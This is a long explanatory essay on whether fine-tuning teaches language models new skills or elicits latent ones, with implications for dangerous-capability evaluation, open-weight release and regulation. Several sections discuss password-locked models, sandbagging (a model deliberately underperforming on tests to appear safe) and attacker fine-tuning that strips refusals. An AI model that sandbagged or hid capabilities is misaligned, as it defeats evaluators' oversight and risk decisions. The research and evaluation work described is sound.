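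Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach composition to a model that has never practised it. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved performance on chains of three to five problems only if earlier supervised training had included chains of two. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, report that a few supervised examples teach the ability if no shortcut solves those examples, and that reinforcement learning does not extend it to deeper compositions. The models' starting points may explain the disagreement, because reinforcement learning needs successes to reward. Yuan and colleagues' model already solved some chains, whereas the model in the film quotation example never succeeded.

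Composition can also replace several old steps with one. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a transformer on chains of simple symbol replacements, so they could check every step it wrote. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote valid steps that each combined several old ones, and it solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more samples. These combined steps look more like a new skill than a reordering of old steps, because the model no longer writes the old ones. But the researchers analysed what the model wrote, and the network might still carry out the old steps internally.

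Some arrangements are also harder to learn than others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target value. The models mastered expressions that divided the work evenly between two parts before deep, lopsided ones. They remained unreliable on some lopsided expressions even when these were no deeper than others. If having the component skills were enough, the arrangement should matter less.

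It seems better to call a skill new only if the network could not already produce the arrangement of parts that the skill requires. Requiring new parts would rule out every skill, because all networks, including untrained ones, compute by adding, multiplying and applying a few other simple operations. Counting every new arrangement would make even putting answers in a required format a new skill. Chaining functions was new to Yuan and colleagues' model, unless the first stage of training had merely hidden it. Once the model could chain functions in general, it could often handle pairs it had never seen, so its ability with a particular new pair was latent before anyone tested it.

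### Matching any network to any algorithm

We can judge whether a circuit did the same job before training only if we know what algorithm it carries out. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show that almost any network can pass a common test for whether it carries out a given algorithm.

One test uses short passages in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi then gives it to someone, whom the model has to name as Juana. A simple algorithm for this task works out whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. To test whether a model uses this algorithm, researchers look for internal activity that holds the result of the first step. They copy that activity from a run on one passage into a run on another and check whether the answer changes as it would if the model used the algorithm. Because the result may be spread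 over many units, they first train a map that rearranges the activity to gather the result in one place.

If the map can be any reversible function, a match proves very little. Sutter and colleagues prove that any algorithm for a task can then match any network that does the task, given a few assumptions they consider reasonable, such as that no layer loses information about the input and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. In their experiments, with a powerful enough map, even language models with random weights that could not do the task matched the algorithm perfectly. The match came from the map, much as a powerful probe can learn a task by itself. Without limits on the map, a circuit definition therefore faces the same objection as the simplest counterfactual one, because even a random network seems to contain the circuit already.

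Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which cannot perform complicated calculations of their own. In a model with 410 million weights, the success of linear maps followed the model's progress on the task fairly closely, while the most powerful maps succeeded even before training. This makes linear maps attractive, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring them. Networks appear to store some information in non-linear ways, which linear maps would miss. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may learn part of the task too.

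Another approach is to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. As the 410-million-weight model trained, simpler maps could achieve a perfect match, which suggests that the network was doing more of the computation and the map less. A researcher could plot accuracy against complexity, much like success rates at different budgets. But nobody has a principled rule for how complex a map may be, so a yes-or-no verdict would still need an arbitrary cut-off.

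Requiring the map to work on new inputs is easier to justify, because a skill has to work on new inputs too. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that were not in its training data, the match broke down. But the maps for random networks did work on new passages with familiar names, so researchers still have to decide how different the new inputs must be.

Studies of latent skills can add another check because they compare two networks. Researchers could fit a simple map to the trained model and apply it unchanged to the original. If the map also worked there, that would be good evidence that both networks hold the same intermediate result in the same form. The map would have to be simple because a powerful one might do the task itself for both networks. A failure would be harder to interpret because training can change how a network stores a quantity without changing how the network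 uses it.

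## Tests on models whose history is known

Researchers who control a model's training can test whether it has a skill without inferring this from its circuits. They can teach a model the skill and then hide it, or keep the relevant material out of a model's training data, and measure how much further training each model needs to do the task. These tests assume a slightly stricter form of the historical definition, in which a skill from earlier training is latent if later training hid it without removing it.

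Later training might destroy a skill instead of only hiding it, and the model would give the same bad answers either way. A complete record of the training data would not show which had happened, so researchers also need evidence that the skill survived.

### Skills hidden behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the answers of a much weaker model. If a model succeeds with the password, the skill must still be in its weights, because the password is too short to contain it. Greenblatt and colleagues say a model has a capability if it succeeds with some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the capability. For translating French words, an instruction to imitate a professional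 translator is reasonable, but a French dictionary is not. The historical and counterfactual definitions therefore agree about these models by design.

The researchers then tried to recover the skills by fine-tuning without the password. They tested models with about 7 billion weights on writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. On the tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each short answer contains less information and is easier to memorise.

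One solved problem can hardly teach a model to program, so the demonstration must mainly have unlocked an ability the model already had. Two other results support this. When a model's programming and mathematics abilities were both locked, demonstrations of one helped to recover the other. On two of the four tasks, even training on the weak model's poor answers made the locked model slightly more accurate.

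Recovery was less complete when the demonstrations were poor. Demonstrations from a mediocre model raised the locked models above that model's level but often left them far below the level they reached with the password. When the task was to explain mistakes in code, a large gap remained even with good reference explanations. The gap nearly disappeared when the demonstrations came from the model that the locked model had learned to imitate when given the password. The locked model therefore had the skill all along, and it probably couldn't imitate the reference explanations well.

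Reinforcement learning was less dependable. One method recovered most of the programming skill using 32,000 sampled answers, but only if the model's visible answers were good enough to earn some rewards. The method did worse on mathematics when the model was imitating a model that almost never solved the problems. The model's performance with the password shows that it had the mathematical skill, yet a test with a limit of 32,000 rewarded answers would classify that skill as new. The test's result depended on how the researchers had hidden the skill as well as on the skill itself.

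*The Elicitation Game* (ICML 2025) makes the same point with a second way of hiding skills. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), a password-locked model learns to give different outputs when the password is missing, and further training, called circuit breaking, makes its internal activity differ too. On a programming task, prompting failed to recover skills hidden this way, but fine-tuning succeeded. Anyone who tested only with prompts might have concluded that the skill was absent, even though it had the same origin as a skill behind an ordinary password.

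Hiding a skill better also makes it harder to confirm that the model still has it. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that failing to recover a skill is weak evidence about the recovery method unless the model demonstrably retains the skill. They trained a model to withhold certain flaws it found in computer code, and looked for the correct answers in its private reasoning. They also trained it to resist fine-tuning, which made recovery harder. A skill can therefore be hard to recover because it is well hidden, so the difficulty doesn't show that the model has to learn it from scratch.

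A skill that appears after little training is more informative, but the result still needs a comparison, most naturally with models that never had the skill. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that training on one correct demonstration fully restored the performance of every deliberately underperforming model it tested. It also warns that a large improvement after training may be a false sign of a hidden skill.

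### Skills left out of training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after filtering out biology text that could be relevant to weapons. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions as a proxy for such knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps.

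The result was clearer with fine-tuning on unrelated text, which quickly restored the knowledge of models that had learned the material and then undergone circuit breaking but didn't improve the filtered models. The text was not about the tested topics, so it could hardly have taught the answers. The filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage with the relevant facts, so filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to find and use them in a text.

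In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much training it took to restore hidden knowledge and to teach absent knowledge in the same setting. They trained models with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, some of them without its biology articles. They also trained a model on all of Wikipedia and then applied "unlearning", further training meant to remove knowledge of biology. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model did.

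| Model | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Learned biology, then unlearned it | 13 million |
| Trained without biology articles | 85 million |
| Trained without biology or related subjects | 92 million |
| Learned biology in designated weights, later deleted | 92 million |

Restoring the hidden knowledge took about a seventh as much text as teaching it to the most strictly filtered model, a much smaller gap than the one between models A and B. The unlearned model saw 13 million tokens, about a tenth of the roughly 140 million tokens of biology in the full training set, so some of its recovery may have been new learning. The test also measured how well the models predicted text, which may not reflect how well they could answer questions or do other tasks.

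The last row is a good test of the historical definition. During training, the researchers steered what the model learned about biology into a small set of weights, which they then set to zero. The model had learned biology, yet after this it needed as much text as the strictly filtered model. The definition therefore has to require that the knowledge survived, because a definition based only on whether a model had once learned something would give the wrong answer here.

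The size of the gap also depends on how thoroughly researchers remove the material. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They then fine-tuned the models on medical text until they matched a model trained on unfiltered data. A model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as much text as a model that had been trained on medical content and then made to unlearn it. By the same comparison, a model that read medical tokens but was never trained to predict them needed three times as much, and one trained with those tokens blanked out needed 13 times as much.

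Removing whole documents leaves medical phrases in documents about other things, and a model can learn from them, so "never taught" is a matter of degree. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English text. Initial performance was a poor guide to what a model had been taught, because the unlearned model began with much worse predictions of medical text than the filtered models but needed less training to catch up.

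### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that the time a model takes to relearn something has no reliable baseline. Nobody can say how many steps would show that the knowledge was hidden and how many would show that it was gone. They propose a more exact criterion for facts that nobody could guess. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model that learned the date would presumably have ended up with slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the weights afterwards would not be predictably different in the two cases. In symbols, if Y is the answer, θ the weights after the original training and U the unlearning process, then

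I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information. This makes the historical definition precise for single facts, since it asks whether the weights still carry a trace of what the model learned.

Deeb and Roger looked for traces of unlearned knowledge by making a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retraining it on four-fifths of them, and testing it on the rest. Because the facts are unrelated, the retraining cannot teach the answers to the test questions. When the facts came from pretraining, models subjected to any of three kinds of unlearning recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Some of that accuracy comes from guessing on multiple-choice questions, so the share of knowledge recovered is probably a little lower.

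Their experiment with invented birthdays has a better control. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after training on some of them and answering questions about others. The researchers taught the birthdays to another model by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to suppress them. Its accuracy fell to 35%, close to that of the model that had never learned them. Retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%. The two models would have scored about the same on an ordinary test, even though one still held information about the birthdays that retraining could recover.

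This test separates elicitation from teaching more cleanly than any of the other experiments, and it doesn't depend on a cut-off for the amount of training. However, it works only for facts that can't be inferred from one another. Practising some programming problems helps with others, so Deeb and Roger say that their test doesn't extend to skills such as coding. The test also can't prove that a fact is gone, because each fact might be hidden separately, and uncovering some would then not uncover the rest.

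### Facts that surface under repeated sampling

In all these experiments, researchers hid or removed the knowledge on purpose. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) instead studied facts that an ordinary model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, could already sometimes produce. The facts were codes for medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia (loss of coordination). Before fine-tuning, the researchers sampled 50 answers for each of 800 terms and counted a code as latent if at least one answer was right. They then trained the model on all 800 codes for 20 passes through the data.

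The model learned latent codes in 2.9 passes on average and other codes in 11.4. After adjusting for how common the terms and codes were in medical sources, the hazard ratio was about 2.6, which means that, averaged over training, a latent code the model had not yet learned was about 2.6 times as likely to be learned next as a comparable non-latent code. Latent codes that were right in at least 10% of samples took one pass on average, compared with 3.4 for the other latent codes.

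Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain much of this. The collection has 18,961 codes, so 50 random guesses would include the right one only about 0.3% of the time. The codes that the model can produce within 50 samples therefore tend to be the same ones it learns within a few passes of training. This is only a tendency, because the model also learned 69.7% of the codes that never appeared in its samples, although it generally learned them more slowly.

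A second experiment is closer to Deeb and Roger's test. The researchers trained the model on 400 codes from another collection and tested it on 379 codes that it had not trained on and did not initially get right. The model got only 22 of these right at some point, but it was far more likely to do so for codes that had surfaced in the samples, with a hazard ratio of about 14. With so few successes, the estimate is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 43). Still, because the model had not trained on these codes, the result is better evidence of elicitation than the faster learning of the first 800.

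The researchers neither controlled nor knew what was in this model's pretraining data, so they used the frequency of terms and codes in medical sources as a rough substitute. The model learned codes faster if they appeared more often in research articles, or if their terms were linked to more diseases. We would expect this under the historical definition, but these measures fall well short of a record of what the model had seen.

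### Hidden skills and half-learned ones

Skills that researchers hide may be easier to recover than skills that have never surfaced. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their locked models may follow a simple rule about the password, whereas ordinary models may fail to show a skill for more complicated reasons. They had also trained the locked models to give excellent answers whenever the password was present. A skill that a model had never used as a whole might be much less ready.

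They tested part of this worry with small models that apply chains of simple functions to numbers. Some models learned the functions first and then learned to hide half of them. Others trained from the start on good answers with the password and bad answers without it. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations as the first to recover the hidden skill, though still not many. These models learned the skill and the disguise together, so no later training had covered the skill up. We would still call it latent, so the historical definition should not require that the hiding came afterwards.

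Knowledge that researchers insert may also behave differently from knowledge a model picks up in pretraining. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then unlearned them in the usual way, using three methods. With two of the methods, retraining recovered little of the unlearned information. The same methods had failed to remove facts the model had learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes more superficial changes, which would fit the thin wrappers that Jain and colleagues found. Results from inserted facts may therefore not hold for facts learned in pretraining.

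With these cautions, we can compare three definitions on cases whose history is clear. In the table, we set the budget for the training definition at ten demonstrations, or at 32,000 rewarded answers where only rewards are available.

| Case | History | Prompt that doesn't supply the skill | Training within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming skill behind a password | Latent | Latent | Latent |
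| Mathematical skill behind a password, rewards only, hardly any correct visible answers | Latent | Latent | New |
| Biology that filtering removed | New | New | New |
| Telephone number issued after pretraining | New | New | Latent |

The definitions agree when a skill is complete and lightly hidden, or when the model was never trained on the material and would need a lot of it to learn the skill. They disagree when the training method cannot bring out a skill the model has, or when the missing material is so short that one example can supply it. In both cases, the definition based on training history gives the more sensible account of what the model already had.

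Knowing a model's training history is less helpful when the earlier training only partly taught a capability. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) pretrained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned them to answer questions about some of these people, and tested them on the others. According to a companion part of *Physics of Language Models*, the models answered over 96.6% of the test questions correctly when pretraining had presented each biography in several wordings with the sentences in different orders, but only 9.7% when each biography had appeared in a single form.

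In the first case, the facts were latent on any reasonable definition, because the fine-tuning contained no information about the people in the test. The second case is harder to classify, because a model can often reproduce a text from its training data without being able to answer questions about it. If it can recite a person's biography, someone could prompt it to do so and then ask for the birthplace, which would make the fact latent by the counterfactual definition. But fine-tuning on questions and answers mostly failed to bring the facts out, so by that test they were not latent. The researchers know the full training history, since they wrote every biography and chose every question, but this doesn't settle whether knowing where someone was born includes being able to say so when asked.

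## Which definitions support judgments of risk

People who have to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release can often leave open whether it "already" had some skill. They need answers to more practical questions:

- What could someone who has the weights and a given budget get the model to do?
- What could the model do in deployment, without further training?
- What would releasing the model add to what people can do already?

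The answers can differ for a single model. Suppose no prompt gets a model to produce a working recipe for a poison, but $20,000 of fine-tuning does. Suppose also that a free model produces the same recipe after $15,000 of fine-tuning. Someone with the first model's weights and $20,000 can get the recipe, while a customer who can only send prompts cannot. Publishing those weights would not make the recipe easier to get, because the free model is cheaper to adapt.

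OpenAI asked two of these questions separately before it released gpt-oss-120b, a language model whose weights anyone can download. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI tested whether attackers could fine-tune the model to what the company calls High capability in biology or cyber, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

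### What someone with the weights could do

Budget definitions fit this question because the question includes a budget, but that budget has to match the resources of the people who might misuse the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's researchers took the role of an attacker using gpt-oss-120b. They assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect data on harmful tasks and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

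The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Afterward, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and to find errors another model had inserted in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges.

The released model scored zero on written questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer, while the trained version beat an expert baseline of about 20%. The trained version still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, and its hacking scores hardly rose. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to the browser and to the model no longer refusing. Neither helped much with hacking, where the original model had never refused.

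Rewarding compliance teaches a model hardly any biology, so the gain from it counts as elicitation under almost any definition. The browser can supply facts that the model never learned. Both gains count equally towards what an attacker could do, because attackers have browsers too. It is still useful to know how much of a model's apparent safety comes from refusals, which are easy to remove. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), which OpenAI had to approve before publication, recommended separating failures due to refusal from failures due to lack of capability. OpenAI then reported results for a version trained only to stop refusing.

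OpenAI concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability, partly because it generally scored below o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had also judged to be below High. Outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion because, as METR points out, OpenAI has not published the scores that would count as High.

The tests also give only a lower limit on what the imagined attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple. They also did not train the model on the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of its pretraining data, which someone with millions of dollars could try. One comparison suggests that this would not easily make the model more capable. OpenAI's o4-mini had similar general abilities and about twice as much biology in its pretraining data as the tested model, but the two did about equally well on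 biology tests.

Matching the budget to a single attacker's can still understate the risk, because people share their results. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the new weights. If the start-up spends $5 million on retraining, others may be able to use the retrained model by paying only for the download.

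The right sample budget also depends on what the attacker is doing. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of their professional-level hacking problems. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts in private, but hundreds of failed attacks on a live system would probably attract attention.

Developers' current policies also describe the required effort in terms of an attacker. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tests should approximate everything the relevant attacker could get out of a model. They should use the strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version that rarely refuses, with fine-tuning if the weights will be public. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower limit on what the model can do. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) confirms that the *Preparedness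 Framework* is still the foundation of its approach.

Anthropic once set elicitation effort at 1% of compute. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company replaced this with a general requirement to match the efforts expected of potential adversaries. The change makes sense, because 1% rises from $1 million to $10 million when the cost of a training run rises from $100 million to $1 billion, but terrorists' resources do not grow with the developer's spending. The version that took effect in July 2026 sets no fixed amount. Its thresholds describe whom a model would help, such as people with basic technical training, or a team with millions of dollars that would otherwise need a world-leading specialist.

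A failed search cannot prove that a skill is absent, so a developer may have to act before anyone has demonstrated the skill. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. Its policy calls for safeguards at that level even during development.

### What the model could do without further training

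For deployment, the relevant definition is counterfactual and excludes training. Under this definition, a model has a harmful capability if, with its weights fixed, some input it might plausibly receive would lead to the harmful behaviour. Harding and Sharadin had to exclude prompts that supply the answer, but a risk assessment has less reason to exclude them. If a deployed model can look up a missing fact and use it, the harm is the same as if the fact had been in its weights.

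Evaluators often fine-tune a model even when nobody will be able to fine-tune it in deployment. They do this to find out what the unchanged model might do if some input triggered a behaviour that their tests had missed. Redwood Research calls this generalization-bounding elicitation and distinguishes it from human-bounding elicitation, which estimates the most that people could get a model to do by prompting it, modifying it or building tools around it.

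Setting an upper limit on what people can do with a model mainly requires comparing their labour and skill with the testers'. A test team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists it stands in for. But it cannot stand in for everyone who works on open models, and their methods will improve. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the tests as methods improve and restrict the model if necessary. Once the weights are public, the developer can repeat the tests to warn people but can no longer restrict the model.

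Bounding how a model will generalise is harder, because the model may do worse in tests than in use. It might even deliberately underperform to appear safe, which researchers call sandbagging. Redwood Research considers two ways to deal with this.

The method that takes fewer resources is to train one version of the model to help with any request, and then prompt it to attempt the dangerous tasks. A general reluctance to cause harm should show up during this training, where the developer can correct it. The training might never correct a model that deliberately underperforms on only a few important tasks, so the developer also needs evidence that such targeted sandbagging is unlikely. For example, the developer could show that the model cannot work out a sandbagging strategy when asked to.

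The other way is to fine-tune the model for the dangerous skill itself, using some tasks for training and others for testing. This removes sandbagging only if the model also sandbags on the training tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly assigns five to each set. If the model sandbags on only one of the ten tasks, that task has a 50% chance of being in the test set, and the model would then never be trained on it.

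Making the training and test tasks more alike would reduce this problem but create another, because the model might learn the skill during training. Redwood Research suggests that even GPT-2 could probably learn to behave harmfully whenever "2024" appears in its prompt, so passing that test after training on it would be little evidence about the original model. Developers might therefore make the two sets less similar to get "elicitation without learning", but then a model could sandbag only on the test tasks. They still have to distinguish eliciting from teaching when they decide how similar the two sets should be.

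Beth Barnes, a co-founder of METR, proposed a rule for this choice in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, an interview with podcast host Daniel Filan. Evaluators should develop their prompts and training on one set of tasks and measure performance on another. Ideally, the two sets should differ about as much as the test tasks differ from the real activity. If a prompt works despite that difference, a user could keep using it all the time.

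If a model fails a task even after direct training on it, it matters less whether training teaches skills or elicits them, because the training could have done either. Barnes said she would be much more reassured by a model that could not fit training data for something the dangerous task clearly requires, such as recognising whether a strategy is promising. But she also said that models usually do about as well as people when the dataset is reasonably large. Such failures may therefore be rare, and Redwood Research's warning that training can fail for mundane reasons applies to them too.

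### What release would add

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure what a model contains about a task by how much the model's weights shorten the shortest program for that task. They suggest using this measure to judge risk, arguing that if the reduction is small for a harmful task, releasing the weights does not make the task easier. But nobody can yet measure the reduction directly.

Even a perfect measurement could misstate what releasing a model adds. By this standard, AlphaZero's weights contain very little about superhuman Go, yet publishing them would spare everyone the expense of the training run. The measure can also overstate what a release adds because it compares the model with no model at all, so a copy of a model that is already public would score as high as the original.

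A more useful measure would be how much a release reduces the cost of the cheapest way to do the harmful task. In the poison example, the cheapest way costs $15,000 with or without the release, so the release adds nothing. This measure depends on what else is available, as it should, but evaluators then have to choose a baseline.

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open models and found that, on most biology tests, at least one of them scored at or near the same level. They fine-tuned only gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what attackers could do with the other models, which would make the release look riskier than it was. But they warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each adds little capability. If each of ten models scores three points above the one before, the last is 30 points above the starting point.

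A fixed baseline avoids this problem. For its High level in biology, OpenAI asks how much a model would help a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. One of Anthropic's thresholds for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. A new model could therefore exceed such a threshold even if it adds little to what free models offer. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant risks from its models in absolute terms, even when it thinks they add little to the risk from other developers.

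### Legal tests

In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, covered certain large models that performed well at seriously dangerous tasks or "could be easily modified to exhibit" such performance. A model was covered even if safeguards stopped ordinary users from reaching the dangerous capability. This was a budget definition, but the order did not specify how much data, money or expertise still counted as easy. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

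The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about whose effort matters. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods. These methods must minimize underestimation of the model's capabilities and deception by the model, and must match the abilities of likely misusers and the expected uses of the model. Examples include fine-tuning, prompting, tools and more computation while the model runs. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) allows less advanced methods if they conclusively rule out systemic risk. This exception is hard to meet because it is hard to prove that a skill is absent.

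Signing the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use the chapter to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The requirement covers both what misusers could extract from the model and what the model might do in ordinary use. The company still has to decide who the likely misusers are, and a test that assumes a lone novice may miss what a well-funded group could extract.

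The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act instead cover when someone who modifies a model becomes legally responsible as the provider of a new one. This happens if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the guidelines' "indicative criterion", which is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this threshold more like a fixed rule. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach it.

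The rule does not depend on where a skill came from. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that it applies only to companies other than the original provider, whose own later training never creates a new model. The same fine-tuning could therefore count as creating a new model if another company did it, but as updating the old one if the original provider did. The rule may be a sensible way to assign legal duties, but it would be a poor description of what the model could do before the fine-tuning.

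### A test passed after 5,000 expert examples

Suppose a model scores 5% on a test of a hazardous skill with a pass mark of 60%. Evaluators fine-tune it on 5,000 examples written by experts, none of which appears in the test, and its score rises to 80%. If each example takes an expert half an hour at $100 an hour, the examples cost $250,000. Suppose also that encoding all the answers with the original model would take 1.5 million bits. The definitions support different conclusions about this case.

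| Definition | What the pass shows | What to test next |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, without training | The fine-tuned model has the skill, but the original may not | Whether any prompt gets the original to pass |
| Budget | The skill is latent for anyone who can obtain such examples | Whether 50 or 500 examples are enough |
| Description length | About 1.5 million bits of answers, plus the questions and code, are enough | Whether a much smaller adapter also works |
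| Circuit reuse | Nothing yet | Whether the parts that do the task did the same job before |
| Training history | Nothing yet | What the training records contain, and whether training on some facts brings out others |

Under OpenAI's 2021 definition, which allowed fine-tuning on much less data than pretraining used, the original model could count as capable. That conclusion would be premature, because 1.5 million bits of fine-tuning data could include a great many facts. Evaluators could test it by giving the same 5,000 examples to a similar model that had never seen hazardous material. If that model rose to 75%, the examples probably taught most of the skill. If it reached only 15%, much more of the skill probably came from the original model.

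The result matters most if the developer plans to publish the weights, since anyone with the examples or $250,000 could repeat the training. The evaluators haven't shown that a novice could do so without expert help, but they haven't ruled it out, since a cheaper method might exist. If customers can only send prompts, the result is weaker evidence of danger, though it justifies a harder search for prompts that work. If the company also lets customers fine-tune the model, the training becomes part of normal use. The risk added by the release depends on whether an existing open model would pass after the same training.

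A company that fine-tuned the model this way would be far below the threshold in the EU's one-third rule, even though the modified model can now do something dangerous. If each example has 1,000 tokens and the model is trained on all of them three times, it processes 15 million tokens. For a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, that is about a millionth of the original compute.

### Reporting costs without deciding what was latent

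Evaluators could report only the resources needed to reach each level of performance, without asking whether training elicited a skill or taught it. Filan asked Barnes how to tell eliciting a capability from "just getting the model to do something", given that nobody has a good formal account of capability. Barnes replied that a working definition, such as being able to do most tasks of a certain form, seemed good enough, and that the harder problem was working out what makes tasks difficult. She wants a reliable scale of dangerous capability that researchers can plot against variables such as elicitation effort.

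Measuring risk by the cost of making a model dangerous seems right for judging what a particular attacker can do today. If two models each cost $250,000 to make dangerous by the cheapest available method, the attacker faces the same obstacle with either, wherever the models' skills came from.

The reason a skill takes effort to obtain from a model matters more for predicting how that effort will change. Suppose two models currently require equal effort, but one has the whole skill locked behind a password and the other lacks thousands of facts. If the password leaks, the first model will require almost no effort. Someone will still have to supply the facts to the second, although this could become easier if another person published them. An evaluator should therefore allow a larger safety margin for the first model, but measurements of current effort alone would not show the need for it.

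Barnes made a prediction of this kind when METR tested an early version of GPT-4. The model often wrote as if its prompt contained text that was not there. She reasoned that its internal activity must differ when it is making text up, so fine-tuning could probably fix the problem. Her team corrected such errors by hand during the tests. She said later models had mostly stopped making them. She was less sure how easily training could fix errors that require a model to know how confident it should be.

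Evidence about circuits could improve such predictions. If the fine-tuned model does the hazardous task with components that already worked before fine-tuning, there may be an easier way to activate them, and the skill may carry over to related tasks. But the evidence doesn't show how many resources the easier method would take or whether anyone will find it, so it cannot replace testing whether the model can be made to do the task with a fixed amount of resources.

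Training history is most useful for deciding what to do next. If a dangerous skill came from particular documents, the developer can leave them out of the next model's training data, whereas adding refusals would leave the skill in place. Training history is a poor guide to safety when the material missing from training is as short as the telephone number, because anyone who has it can easily add it. But if that material is all an attacker lacks, the model doesn't help by repeating it.
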